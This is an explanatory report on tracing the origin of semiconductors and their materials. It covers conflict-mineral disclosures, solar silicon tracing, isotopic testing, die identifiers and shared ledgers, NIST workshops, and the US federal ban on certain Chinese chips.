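Apple bases the findings in its report for 2025 partly on information from third-party audit programmes, according to a passage quoted by 9to5Mac.

Detail is lost each time a company combines its suppliers' answers. GAO found that some suppliers answer for everything they sell, including products the customer never bought. If the packaging company lists 60 gold refiners, the wire in this chip may have come from only one of them, and the designer cannot tell which. About two-thirds of companies told the SEC that complex supply chains or a lack of product-level information made the work difficult, and 43 per cent reported incomplete or inaccurate answers from suppliers. Some distributors refused to fill in the form because they had not made the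 parts.

Audit programmes also withhold some information because smelters regard their sources as commercial secrets. One programme may publish only a combined list of countries for all the smelters it covers. The halt to its audits in China will probably also shorten its list of approved smelters. American politicians already worry about how much of these minerals is processed in China.

### How many companies can name the source

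In 2023, 1,017 companies filed reports. GAO estimated from a random sample of 100 that 63 per cent of filers reached at least a preliminary view on where their minerals came from, up from 49 per cent in 2015. Almost all of the increase came from companies that found their minerals might be from the DRC region.

Full investigations produced much worse results. Of the companies that carried one out, 62 per cent could not determine whether their minerals came from the region, and 33 per cent concluded that they might have. The rest gave no clear answer, and no company in the sample ruled the region out. Only 15 per cent said they could tell whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of those companies said the minerals had not.

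The earlier figures in the table come from GAO (2016), GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2021) and GAO's *Conflict Minerals* review of the 2022 reports.

| Year of filing | Could not determine the source after investigating |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 67% |
| 2020 | 44% |
| 2022 | 53% |
| 2023 | 62% |

Each of the recent estimates could be wrong by up to 10 percentage points, so the rise from 2022 to 2023 may be due to chance. The rise since 2020 is probably real. One industry stakeholder told GAO that manufacturers may be putting less pressure on smelters to accept audits, which could partly explain the rise. Companies were about as unsure in 2023 as they had been in 2015, despite having a common form, an audit programme and nearly a decade of practice.

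### Effects on violence and on miners

GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the eastern DRC. It compared territories that the rule was likely to affect strongly with other territories, using monthly data from July 2004 to December 2022 and controlling for factors such as mineral prices and earlier violence. In the affected territories, violence spread around small gold mines. In an average affected territory with gold mines, a violent event was 43 to 95 per cent more likely in any given month after the law than before it.

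Several academic studies that GAO reviewed also found harm. Parker and Vadheim (2017), looking at the years before 2013, found more looting and more violence against civilians. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018) found more battles, looting and violence in territories with an average number of gold mines. Bloem (2023) found that the probability of conflict roughly doubled through 2016.

Baik and colleagues (2024) found more mixed results. After companies began filing reports in 2014, conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and more likely in those with an average number of gold mines. A 2017 US State Department cable likewise described fewer armed groups around tin, tantalum and tungsten but no improvement around gold.

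Different starting dates may explain some of the disagreement. GAO counts from when the act passed in July 2010, while Baik and colleagues count from the first reports. In between, the Congolese president banned mining in three eastern provinces for about six months. GAO and related studies use that ban to help define which territories the American law affected most, so it is hard to separate the law's effects from the ban's. The early period also includes the shock of buyers leaving, before tagging schemes had spread. The SEC disputed parts of GAO's method, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change its findings.

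The studies agree most about gold. Armed groups seem to have moved towards gold, which is the hardest mineral to trace, and most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets that the American rule does not cover.

Most of the evidence points to harm to livelihoods. Bloem found 42 to 51 per cent fewer workers at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines that researchers visited, and suggests that some who lost work had more reason to join armed groups. A slightly more encouraging 2020 study found that people living near mines with tagging schemes reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers, although they did not feel safer.

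In June 2026 the leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the rule. They wrote that companies had spent an estimated $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance, figures that date from 2015. They argued that Western buyers had left the region to Chinese firms, and quoted a Rwandan minister's complaint of an "Africa-free" minerals market. They cited the harm found by Parker and Vadheim and GAO's finding that the rule had not reduced violence, but did not mention the decline in conflict around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines.

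The supporters' best evidence is that companies, experts and Congolese officials told GAO the rule had drawn attention to the problem and improved tracing. Some companies now also report on cobalt, which the law does not require. But Congress wanted tracing to bring peace, and GAO's experts doubted that a disclosure rule could do that by itself, because armed groups also make money from roadblocks, timber, kidnapping and other sources.

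### Tracing solar silicon back to quartzite

Solar companies have gone further in tracing silicon than chip companies have, because Customs has held up so many of their goods. Under the 2021 order on Hoshine's silica products, Customs asked for transport records from the quarry onwards, production records for each step and daily process reports, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Provides Guidance on Silica Import Detention Order*. In 2022, solar importers faced further delays when officials demanded proof of where the quartzite came from, PV Tech reported in *US solar facing fresh shipment delays as UFLPA enforcement raises quartzite queries*.

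Xuereb's *Evolving standards for supply chain traceability* describes early audits by the testing firm PI Berlin, which found that most manufacturers' own systems traced a panel only as far back as its solar cells. For earlier stages of production, they depended on hard-to-verify information from other firms.

A full trace starts with the panel's serial number. The panel maker's records link it to a batch of cells, and the cell maker's records link those cells to a batch of wafers. The wafer company can say which ingots it cut that week and which bags of polysilicon went into the crucible. Each bag has a production date. From there the trace becomes less exact, because the polysilicon plant can usually say only which smelters' silicon it was using around that date. The smelter can trace its quartzite only about as precisely.

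The US solar industry association, SEIA, set out the approach in its *Solar Buyers Guide Supply Chain Traceability* (2021) and then turned it into a formal standard, the *Solar and Energy Storage Supply Chain Traceability Standard* (2025), known as SEIA 101. A company must show evidence of due diligence, collect and analyse data, and run a traceability management programme. The standard lists the documents needed for each sale, back to the raw materials. SEIA based it on shipments that Customs had detained and released, which makes it more practical than a list based on the law alone.

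The American National Standards Institute approved the solar transparency standard in 2025, but it is voluntary, as PV Tech's *US solar transparency standard* report (2025) notes. It also does not bind Customs. Orrick's *CBP Anti-Forced Labor Guidance Leaves Solar Sector Wanting* criticised Customs' 2023 guidance for solar importers because it contained no checklist that would guarantee a shipment's release.

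A separate industry scheme, the Solar Stewardship Initiative, grades companies by how far back they can trace their materials. According to PV Tech's *Can the solar industry police itself*, bronze requires a trace to the polysilicon, silver to the smelted silicon and gold to the quartz mine. A company could therefore earn bronze without knowing who smelted its silicon, even though much of the Xinjiang risk lies at the smelting stage.

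The scheme also makes each site compare the quantities of material entering and leaving, and explain any difference. If a plant needs 1.2 tonnes of smelted silicon to make a tonne of polysilicon, it can make at most 7,500 tonnes from 9,000 tonnes of Norwegian silicon. If it bought that much and sold 10,000 tonnes of polysilicon as "Norwegian", the comparison would expose the false claim. But the totals would agree if the plant also bought 9,000 tonnes from Xinjiang, mixed the two and sold only 7,500 tonnes as Norwegian, so only production records can rule out mixing.

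Tracing matters most for Chinese polysilicon. According to Bernreuter Research's *New report*, on a study from Sheffield Hallam University, every polysilicon maker in China very likely uses at least some smelted silicon from Xinjiang. An importer would need good evidence that a particular batch was kept separate to show that it contains no Xinjiang silicon.

### What carries over to chips

The documents for chip-grade polysilicon would be largely the same: quartz and smelter records, polysilicon batch numbers and the wafer company's crucible records. Chip companies have some advantages, because they depend on a handful of polysilicon plants, most of them outside China, and wafer companies already keep detailed batch records, since a small impurity can ruin a customer's chips. A wafer company could ask each polysilicon plant to name its smelters and state whether it keeps silicon from different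 smelters separate. If every smelter were acceptable, the wafer company would not need to know which one supplied a particular wafer.

Other parts of the solar method fit chips less well. A panel maker is only a few steps from the wafer and often belongs to the same group as the company that made it. A chip designer may never deal with the wafer company, so it would need the foundry to get the information for it. If the foundry uses wafers from several companies for the same product, the designer would also need to know which wafer each chip came from. Silicon is a tiny part of a chip's price, so the documents could be worth more to an importer than the silicon itself.

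The largest difference between the solar and chip industries is pressure from Customs. Solar companies built their traceability systems after losing access to the American market for weeks or months at a time. Chip companies have not faced a comparable disruption, so a standard like SEIA 101 will probably spread slowly among them unless a large customer insists on it.

### Isotopes and trace elements

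Documents can be false, so Customs may also use isotopic testing, which can help it assess claims of origin and the risk of mixing, according to McAllister and colleagues. Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different masses. Customs has mainly tested cotton this way because local growing conditions affect the isotopes in the plant, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Importer Due Diligence Should Include Isotopic Testing, CBP Says*. Even for cotton, Customs lacks the capacity to test all imports. In a statement quoted in The Seam's *CBP Update Isotopic Testing Guidance*, it encouraged importers to pay for private tests.

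For silicon, an older idea is to look for trace elements, such as the boron, phosphorus and iron that laboratories measured in solar material for *Trace element analysis in crystalline silicon* (2011). Purification reduces impurities from 1 or 2 per cent of smelted silicon to about one atom in a hundred billion of chip-grade polysilicon. Many of the foreign atoms in the finished wafer arrive later, because the wafer company adds boron or phosphorus and oxygen enters from the quartz crucible. Trace elements might therefore help to identify who grew the crystal, but they are unlikely to identify the mine.

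Isotopes are more promising because chemical purification does not remove them. About 92.2 per cent of natural silicon atoms have mass 28, 4.7 per cent mass 29 and 3.1 per cent mass 30. A laboratory measures small departures from these proportions with a mass spectrometer, which separates atoms by mass, and usually gives the result in parts per thousand:

δ³⁰Si = [(³⁰Si/²⁸Si in the sample) ÷ (³⁰Si/²⁸Si in a standard) − 1] × 1,000

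Paviet-Salomon, Bérail and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Isotopic Analysis for Robust Traceability of Crystalline Silicon Wafers*, tested solar wafers from seven suppliers and found a distinct isotopic footprint for each. They expect the method to work for chips too. They have not yet established what causes the differences, which is a serious gap because if the differences arise while a company purifies silicon or grows crystals, the test may identify the wafer company without revealing anything about the smelter.

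A second paper by the same team, *Potential of Si isotopic composition measurement for traceability of Crystalline Si wafers* (Berail, Barre and colleagues, 2025), found that δ³⁰Si differed by up to 3 parts per thousand between suppliers, but also by up to 1.5 between wafers from one supplier grown under different conditions. If seven suppliers were spread evenly over a range of 3, they would be only 0.5 apart, so a supplier with that much variation would overlap with its neighbours. Measuring the other ratio, ²⁹Si to ²⁸Si, may not help much, because physical processes usually shift both ratios together.

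The test would also work poorly on the 100-tonne example. Even if the listed company's silicon differed from the Norwegian silicon by the full 3 parts per thousand, a 10 per cent share would shift the mixture by only 0.3 parts per thousand. The team's instruments can detect that shift, since they measure δ³⁰Si to better than 0.15 parts per thousand, but it is only a fifth of the variation the team found within one supplier, so nobody could confidently attribute it to blending.

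Laboratories need two kinds of reference sample. The first is a standard with known isotope ratios, used to calibrate the instrument. In *An improved protocol for LA-MC-ICP-MS isotope ratio measurements of natural silicon*, Ren, Rienitz and colleagues (2025) used WASO04, a very pure crystal also used in work towards the new definition of the kilogram. When they sampled it with a laser, the uncertainty in their calibration factor for the ³⁰Si ratio was 0.60 per cent (6 parts per thousand), twice the largest difference between the wafer suppliers. Berail and colleagues achieved far lower uncertainty with a different type of laser and a relative measurement, so results from different laboratories may not be comparable unless they agree on a method.

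The other requirement is a collection of authentic samples from the mines, smelters and plants in question. A laboratory cannot match a wafer to a Xinjiang smelter without silicon known to come from that smelter. Such samples are hard to get, and China has now banned dealings with two of the companies that do this testing.

The team's two abstracts report precision but not how often the test would assign a wafer to the wrong source. That error rate matters a great deal when few wafers are tainted. Suppose 20 wafers in every 1,000 contain Xinjiang silicon, and a test correctly classifies 95 per cent of tainted wafers and 95 per cent of clean ones. It would flag 19 of the 20 tainted wafers and 49 of the 980 clean ones, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged wafers would be clean.

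Checking a wafer against its paperwork is a more modest goal that looks realistic sooner. If the wafer company kept samples from each production run, a laboratory could compare a suspect wafer with samples from the run named in its papers. A clear mismatch would justify a closer look at the documents. To test a finished chip, the laboratory would first have to open the package and sample the die, because the resin around it usually contains silica powder from another source.

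## How can a single chip be traced from the wafer to the finished product?

Chip makers can often trace a finished chip back to its exact position on a wafer. This requires an identifier they can still read, and unbroken links between the records of the foundry, the packaging company and everyone who handled the chip afterwards. The trace ends at the wafer, so tracing the silicon further back requires the wafer company's records of its crucibles and polysilicon.

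### One die's records

In the earlier example, a foundry in Taiwan fabricates the power-control chip and an OSAT in Malaysia packages it. The foundry processes wafers in batches called lots, often of 25, and a laser scribes a number on each wafer. A die has no number of its own yet, but its column and row on the wafer identify it.

After fabrication, a tester probes and grades each die. On many digital chips, it also writes an electronic chip identifier (ECID) into one-time programmable memory. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting Chips For Traceability*, an ECID records the lot, wafer number, die position and test program. After the outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) cuts up the wafer, a die without an ECID is traceable only if the OSAT has recorded every move.

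Amkor, a large OSAT, traces processor packages with a dot code on each substrate, the small base that holds the die. The code gives the substrate's lot and its original position on a larger panel. A camera reads the code at every stage, and the factory records the process and equipment used. At the end, it marks a new code on the outside of the package and links it to the substrate code.

For one die, the full set of records might look like this:

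| Step | What the company records | Link to the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Lot A, wafer 7, column 14, row 9 | Wafer number, which leads back to the wafer company |
| Wafer test | Pass, test program, ECID | Position on the wafer |
| Packaging | Package code, machines, batches of wire and resin | Which die the machine picked up |
| Reel | Reel number, pocket in the tape | Package code |
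| Circuit board | Board serial number, position on the board | Package code, or only the reel number |
| Server | Server serial number | Board serial numbers |

Huntley, whose company sells traceability software, calls a part's recorded location in the factory a "virtual" identifier. It can identify even a capacitor with no code on it. But once the part leaves the production line, somebody can connect it to its record only by reading or measuring something on the part itself.

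Records also expire. Amkor's *Unit Level Traceability for Automotive Customers* (2019) gives a retention period of at least 15 years for car makers and five years for commercial customers. With five-year retention, a server operator investigating an eight-year-old chip might be able to read its code but find that the packaging company had already deleted the records.

### From 13,500 chips to one

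Suppose lot A contains 25 wafers with 600 dies each, and 90 per cent of the dies pass their tests. The lot then yields

25 × 600 × 0.9 = 13,500 good dies.

If a chip fails in a server and the engineers have only its lot code, it could be any of those 13,500 chips. A wafer number narrows the search to about 540 chips, and a die identifier narrows it to one. Likewise, if the foundry learns that one wafer came from a supplier whose polysilicon is of doubtful origin, it can limit the problem to 540 chips only if the chips can still be matched to their wafer number.

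Suppose the distributor in Singapore fills a reel with 2,000 chips from lot A and 1,000 of the same design from lot B. The factory in Mexico puts one chip on each of 3,000 boards. The foundry then reports a fault on wafer 7 of lot A. If the 2,000 chips are a random sample of lot A, about 80 of them came from that wafer.

| What the board factory has recorded | Boards it must recall |
|---|---|
| Die identifier of every chip | About 80 |
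| Lot code of every chip | 2,000 |
| Reel label listing both lots | 3,000 |

With only the reel label, a failed chip could have come from either lot, so the number of possible dies doubles to 27,000. A wrong label is worse, because if the distributor leaves lot A's label on the mixed reel and the fault is in lot B, the factory will find no affected boards and leave 1,000 suspect ones in use.

An importer has a similar problem if customs officers question the silicon in lot B. Unless the importer can tell the boards apart, it will need silicon records for both lots. Anyone who can read the mixed chips' identifiers can sort them again, which is impossible with molten silicon mixed under mass balance.

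Few factories have made full use of die identifiers. Semiconductor Engineering's *Plugging Gaps In The IC Supply Chain* reported that most companies were still grouping chips by lot, wafer or test grade.

### Maps of wafers, reels and boards

The SEMI standard E142 gives factories a common way to record where each die has been. It represents anything that holds devices, such as a wafer, tray, reel or circuit board, as a map. Software attaches layers of data to the positions on the map. Critical Manufacturing's *CM SEMI E142 Schema*, the documentation for one factory software system, lists four kinds of layer, for test grades, device identifiers, other device data and transfers.

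An engineer can trace a die that has no readable code by working back through the records of its transfers. One transfer layer might show that the die from column 14, row 9 of wafer 7 went to position 3 on metal strip 52. A later one might show that the packaged chip moved from the strip to pocket 1,206 of a reel.

The 2020 revision of E142 added the links to raw materials and process conditions, along with reels and circuit boards, according to Sun in *Standard for Substrate Mapping Recently Updated*. These links could help a chip designer whose packaging company lists 60 gold refiners, because an E142 record could identify the batch of wire in a given chip. The wire maker would still have to know which refiner's gold went into that batch.

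The maps can also contain errors that are hard to notice. *Major Revision Underway for SEMI E142* (Sun, 2026) explains that wafer testers often use their own coordinates, which probably do not match those in the standard. On a wafer 30 columns wide, a die that the tester places in column 3, counting from the left, is in column 28 if the packaging machine counts from the right. Without conversion, the record would point to the wrong die, but one that exists and has a plausible history. SEMI's task force planned to vote in August and September 2026 on a method for converting between coordinate systems.

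OSATs were slow to adopt E142 because their profit margins are thin. In Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*, Huntley says customers now demand E142 and companies are losing business without it.

### An identifier that reveals nothing

E142 is most useful inside a factory. SEMI's *Specification for Single Device Traceability for the Supply Chain* (T23, first published in 2019) sets minimum requirements for an identifier that travels with the chip from manufacturing to the finished system, whether it is a code on the package or an ECID. Electronics companies wanted a single standard to cite in purchase orders so that they could reject parts whose identifiers were unreadable or did not match the shipping papers.

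SEMI explains that the identifier should reveal nothing about the product, the lot or the quantity shipped, because competitors and hackers could use that information. If a module with several dies fails, its designer sends the module's identifier to the OSAT under their confidentiality agreement. The OSAT returns a manufacturing report and the identifiers of the dies inside. The designer then asks each foundry directly about the die it made, so the OSAT never sees the foundry's answer.

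An ECID containing a lot number and wafer position does not fit this principle very well. A company could keep the ECID inside the chip, where only its own test program can read it, and print a meaningless serial number on the package.

This privacy makes the identifier useless to anyone without the right contracts, including a customs officer who reads the code on a package. To trace the chip, the importer would need cooperation from the OSAT and the foundry, and under the US ban it may have only 30 days to get it.

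### How a chip carries its identity

Good records don't help if they are attached to the wrong chip. Companies therefore use several methods to tie an identifier to a particular piece of silicon, and some of these identifiers are much harder to copy than others.

A mark on the package is the cheapest way to identify a chip. A camera can read it without powering the chip, but a counterfeiter can sand it off and print another. A fused identifier, such as an ECID, is inside the die, so it is harder to change, but someone who reads the stored number may be able to program it into another chip. Attackers can also compromise secret keys stored in fuses.

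A physical unclonable function (PUF) identifies a chip by small manufacturing differences that nobody can control, not by a stored number. The most common kind uses ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell tends to settle at 0 or 1 depending on tiny differences between its transistors, and the pattern across many cells works as a fingerprint.

Some cells are so evenly balanced that their values change from one start-up to the next, so the chip needs error correction. If a PUF uses 256 bytes of memory, or 2,048 cells, and 5 per cent of them change, the new reading will differ from the original in about 100 cells. A reading from a different chip would differ in about half of them, roughly 1,000, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. Companies that sell the technology claim it is "unclonable", but an attacker may be able to steal the key that a chip derives from its fingerprint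 without copying the fingerprint itself.

A signed certificate lets a buyer check a chip without the maker sharing a database of fingerprints. The chip holds a private key, and its maker signs a digital certificate that contains the matching public key. In a check that Mike Borza of the design-software company Synopsys described to Semiconductor Engineering, the buyer verifies the maker's signature, then confirms that the chip has the private key. The buyer's equipment sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the equipment checks the result with the public key. The number is different each time, so a counterfeiter cannot reuse a recorded response.

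| Method | What a successful check shows | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Package mark | The code matches one in the maker's records | Somebody copies or replaces the mark |
| Fused identifier | The die contains a number that the maker assigned | Somebody copies the number or extracts a stored key |
| PUF | The silicon is the same piece that the maker measured earlier | Too many cells change, the chip has no power, or an attacker obtains the derived key |
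| Signed certificate | The chip holds the key that the signer vouched for | Somebody steals a key, or the signer certifies something false |

None of these checks shows that a chip works properly. Nitza Basoco of the test-equipment maker Teradyne recalled that customers of a previous employer had returned faulty devices, which turned out to be chips that somebody had resold after they failed testing. The chips were genuine, so a PUF could have confirmed their identity.

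Certificates can deal with this because the maker can revoke them, but only if buyers check for revocations. Siemens EDA wants manufacturers to assign the identity at the end of testing, so that they don't waste it on bad chips. But Basoco points out that statistical analysis after testing may reclassify a good chip as bad. The maker should therefore issue the certificate after that analysis or be ready to revoke it.

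Many parts cannot use the more secure methods. Small analogue chips often have no room for an ECID or a PUF, and the power-control chip in the example may well be one of them. Capacitors contain no circuits. For such parts, companies sell microscopic laser marks and coatings of diamond dust whose random pattern a camera can recognise. A distributor can spray the dust onto an existing reel, which would identify the parts from then on but could not show where they had been before.

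### What a shared ledger can and cannot do

Even if every chip has a secure identity, a company can still alter its own records. SEMI's two newest traceability standards are meant to prevent this with a shared ledger, a database of which several companies hold copies. T25, published in April 2024 (SEMI, 2024), covers the supply chain after a chip leaves the factory. SEMI's *Specification for Electronic Supply Chain Traceability Using Distributed Ledger Technology* (2025), known as T26, covers the supply chain from the supply of wafers to the final assembly of the system, but not the polysilicon from which the wafers are made. Its listed uses include compliance with export rules.

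Each new block of entries in such a ledger contains a hash of the block before it. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes completely if anyone changes the data. If the OSAT secretly edits last year's entry for wafer 7, the edited block's hash no longer matches the one in the next block, and the other companies can detect the change by comparing their copies.

The ledger can also reveal some false entries when two companies report on the same goods. If the foundry records 13,500 good dies in lot A and the OSAT later registers 14,000 chips from it, at least 500 of them came from somewhere else. But if the foundry enters the wrong wafer supplier, no later entry will contradict it, and the mistake will stay in the ledger. A company can also leave out a sale.

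Somebody outside the company therefore has to check the entries. In a talk summarised in SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026), Prabhu Jayanna of AMD argued that records need both cryptographic proof and independent audits, so that buyers do not rely on a company's own assertions. Another gap is that somebody can replace original parts with counterfeits after assembly, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Uniquely Identifying PCBs, Subassemblies, And Packaging* warns. The ledger would still be correct about the original chip, but that chip would no longer be on the board.

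Cost is a further obstacle. Huntley has seen figures of at least $100,000 for the computer system that each factory would need to take part. Spread over a year's output, that is a tenth of a cent per chip for a plant that ships 100 million chips, but ten cents for one that ships a million specialised chips. Maintenance and the identifiers themselves would add to the cost.

### Packages with dies from several vendors

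High-performance processors, including many used for AI, increasingly combine dies from several vendors, called chiplets, in one package. A package of ten chiplets can contain ten identifiers, but Basoco notes that some may be impossible to read once the dies are stacked. The packaging company therefore has to read them before stacking, and its list of identifiers may be the only evidence of what is inside.

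The package's history then branches into ten separate supply chains, and a gap in any one of them leaves it incomplete.

The vendors may also belong to different ledgers, run by groups of companies that do not trust each other. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (Valapu, Saha and colleagues, 2024) proposes a two-layer design to deal with this, in which the lower layer records the chips and the upper layer rates the companies.

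In the lower layer, only manufacturers can register a new type of chiplet or chip. They then register each device by a hash of its identifier. A seller enters a transfer in the ledger, but ownership does not change until the buyer receives the goods and confirms the transfer. This helps expose thefts in transit. The buyer also reads each device's identifier and looks for its hash in the ledger. If the hash is missing, the system flags the device as suspicious.

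Hashing an identifier may not keep it secret. Valapu and colleagues reason that nobody can work out the original identifier without having the device. That is true of a long random number, but may not be true of ECIDs, which they also allow. If an ECID consisted only of a lot, a wafer and a position, anyone who knew the lot number could calculate the hashes for all 15,000 possible dies in well under a second and compare them with the ledger. Ledger members can also see how many entries the ledger contains, which might give competitors an idea of sales.

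A lookup alone would not catch a clone with a copied identifier either, since the identifier's hash would be in the ledger. The buyer might notice that the ledger lists a different owner, or that two chips have the same identifier, but would need a PUF or a private key to tell which chip is genuine.

The upper layer gives each company a reputation score, which rises by a fixed amount for good conduct and falls by a proportion for bad conduct. Suppose a company gains one point for each good delivery and loses half its score for a fraud. After 100 good deliveries and then one fraud, it has 50 points and needs 50 more good deliveries to recover. Companies with high scores should find it easier to sell, which gives companies a reason to join.

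Valapu and colleagues calculate the scores from the point of view of the buyer's own group, so a vendor can have a good reputation in one ledger and a poor one in another. That seems realistic, given how differently governments and companies judge the same suppliers. But the score penalises only detected fraud, so a vendor that consistently enters false origins without being caught would gain points for it. The system is a research proposal, and its inventors built a simulated supply chain because academics can't easily experiment on a real one.

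### The NIST workshops

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been trying to get the industry to agree on a common approach. It held its first workshop on the subject on 15 April 2025. Most participants came from chip and design-software companies, including AMD, Intel, Qualcomm and Cadence, or from government and universities. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi) reports that the industry participants made traceability their top goal for the coming year and for the period to 2028–2029.

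NIST invited the chip makers' customers to a second workshop on 27 January 2026. Google, Microsoft and IBM spoke for the operators of large data centres, HP for the personal computer industry, and Bosch, Stellantis and Volkswagen for the car industry. The Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon also presented. AMD, Intel, Micron and Qualcomm joined a panel with design-software companies.

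The participants then split into three groups, each of which set its own goals with the chip companies:

| Group | Within a year | By 2028–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and computers | Agree a minimum set of data for automated audits, in six months | Run a trial with that data and estimate the added cost |
| Cars | Define the uses, common terms and limits on sharing business secrets | Design one or more data repositories |
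| Government | Require suppliers to use standard company identifiers; find the least data that customers need to judge trust | Develop and test government traceability schemes across the supply chain |

The data-centre group wanted to finish its trial about six months after agreeing on the data set. It planned to use the same data to test different ways of deciding whom to trust. This would be useful because a car maker and a defence agency may draw different conclusions from identical records.

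The participants broadly agreed that no company could solve the problem alone, but few wanted to replace their own systems with a universal one. They were willing to agree on standards and terminology, but much less willing to expose their data or redesign their processes. They also disagreed about who should pay. Lightman and colleagues expect consumers to eventually bear most of the cost.

The chip industry had already objected to tracing on grounds of secrecy in October 2025, when it commented on a draft NIST framework for tracing manufactured goods. *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association* (2025) argued that a customer may also be a competitor, and might poach a chip's engineers and build its own replacement if it learned who had designed the chip and where. The association, which represents almost the whole US chip industry by revenue, also complained that the draft overlooked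 distributors and companies without fabs, and said that tracing cannot reliably detect hidden changes to a circuit.

SIA wanted a voluntary system that stores links and leaves the data with its owners. It also wanted limits on searches, because a bulk query about one company's parts could reveal its suppliers, customers and sales. The government group, by contrast, wanted to make suppliers identify themselves. According to one comment recorded at the January workshop, the government must prove it is willing to enforce adoption or pay for it.

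NIST published the final framework in September 2026. In *Supply Chain Traceability Principles*, Pease, Wallace and colleagues describe a chain of verifiable links with no central repository, in which companies disclose only the data that others need. This is close to what SIA asked for on storage. It also means a trace works only while each company keeps its data and agrees to give access to it. If the OSAT deleted a packaging record after five years, the link to it would remain but the data could not be retrieved.

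NIST's traceability meta-framework applies to manufacturing in general, and each industry can adapt it, so chip companies still have to decide what to record. The accompanying software was in final review when NIST announced the framework's release in *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework*.

A separate prototype for chips is at an earlier stage. In May 2026, Lightman and colleagues said that NIST would begin work on it within a couple of months but had not decided whether it would cover the whole supply chain or only one segment. Several companies had applied to the government's CHIPS programme, which subsidises the semiconductor industry, for money to work on such prototypes. NIST will probably hold a workshop on their progress in spring 2027.

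## What happens when a buyer must certify who made its chips?

Section 5949's ban on chips from SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and any companies added later takes effect on 23 December 2027. Companies that sell to US federal agencies will then have to certify that their products comply. A proposed rule would let them rely on their suppliers' certificates without an audit. But in a government survey, 44 per cent of companies could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese foundries.

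### Two prohibitions

Section 5949, in the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, contains two prohibitions. The first bars agencies from buying electronic parts, products or services that include a covered semiconductor. Covington's *NDAA Prohibits Government Purchase and Use of Certain Semiconductors* (2023) gives the example of a laptop with a covered part. There is no minimum content, so one cheap covered memory chip is enough to rule out a product. Because the ban includes services, an agency that rents cloud computing may have to ask what memory is in the servers.

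The second prohibition applies only to critical systems, mainly those for intelligence, military command and weapons. For these, an agency may not buy an electronic product that uses another product containing a covered chip. The FAR Council (2026), which writes the federal purchasing rules, gives the example of a ground station that controls a drone. If the drone contains a covered chip, the agency cannot buy the station for a critical system, even if the station itself contains none.

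Contractors may still use covered chips in their own offices, whereas Section 889, an earlier ban on certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, also restricts what contractors use internally (Holland & Knight, 2022).

The ban includes the subsidiaries, affiliates and successors of the three named companies. The Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of Commerce can add any chip company that is "owned or controlled by, or otherwise connected to" the government of China, Russia, North Korea, Iran or any other country that the Commerce Department designates. The location of the factory does not matter. An agency can buy a chip from TSMC's plant in China, or from Hua Hong, another large Chinese foundry, unless one of the secretaries adds Hua Hong to the ban.

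The proposed definition of a semiconductor includes diodes and tiny mechanical sensors as well as processors and memory, so a server board may have dozens of parts to check. Capacitors are not semiconductors, so a buyer would not have to certify who made them, even though capacitors from Hunan Aihua could get a board stopped at the border.

The Council's main concern is that an adversary could hide a backdoor or malicious firmware in a chip during production. The ban deals with this indirectly, by excluding certain makers, and does not require anyone to examine the chip.

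### From inquiry to certificate

The act gave the Council until 23 December 2025 to issue regulations. The Council published a proposed rule on 17 February 2026, eight weeks after that deadline, and took comments until 20 April. It appears not to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. The act itself sets the ban's starting date, so that date does not depend on when the Council finishes.

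Suppose a company wants to sell a federal agency servers whose boards come from the factory in Mexico and contain the power-control chip from the earlier example. Before it bids, it must make a "reasonable inquiry" into who made the chips. It can start with its own records, its suppliers' websites and commercial tools that map supply chains.

If the buyer still does not know who made the chip, it must require its direct supplier, the board factory, to inquire and certify. The factory may have to ask the distributor, which may have to ask the chip's designer in California. The designer knows because it hired the foundry in Taiwan. The inquiry can therefore end before it reaches the wafer company or the smelter, so it is much easier to find out who made a chip than where its silicon came from.

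The server company certifies compliance by submitting its bid. It needs no third-party audit and may rely in good faith on a supplier's certificate, unless it finds a discrepancy or has reason to doubt the certificate. Congress wrote this allowance into the act, according to the Security Industry Association's *Congress Sends NDAA FY23 to Biden’s Desk, Adds Semiconductor Procurement Restrictions* (2022). By contrast, an importer seeking an exception to the Xinjiang ban needs clear and convincing evidence.

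The Council considered asking for supporting documents, such as a hardware bill of materials. It decided against this because of the cost and because the industry makes little use of such documents, but it may add the requirement later. Section 5949 has no criminal or civil penalties of its own, but a company that knowingly gives the government a false certificate may face a suit under the False Claims Act.

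If the company finds a covered chip before bidding, it must disclose what it knows, including who made the chip, what the chip does and whether an alternative exists. The agency then decides whether an exception applies, whether to seek a waiver or whether to choose another bidder.

### Seventy-two hours to report

A contractor that discovers or suspects a covered chip after winning the contract must report it within 72 hours, even if an exception may apply. The act allows up to 60 days for reports about critical systems. The Council chose the shorter period to limit security risks quickly, and it cites similar rules, one of which allows only one business day. The contractor has to report only what it knows by then and need not have finished investigating.

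Contractors that report on time get some legal protection. If another company made or assembled the product, the report cannot make the contractor civilly liable, and the agency cannot use it to declare the contractor unfit for government work. A contractor that made or assembled the product itself gets this protection only if it makes a "comprehensive and documentable effort" to find and remove covered chips.

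These safe harbours make it less risky for a company to look for covered chips, but they do not reward it for looking. A contractor that checks its suppliers' certificates against lot codes may find a reason for suspicion, which it must then report within 72 hours. A contractor that files the certificates unread will usually have nothing to report, and it still complies as long as nothing else gave it cause for doubt.

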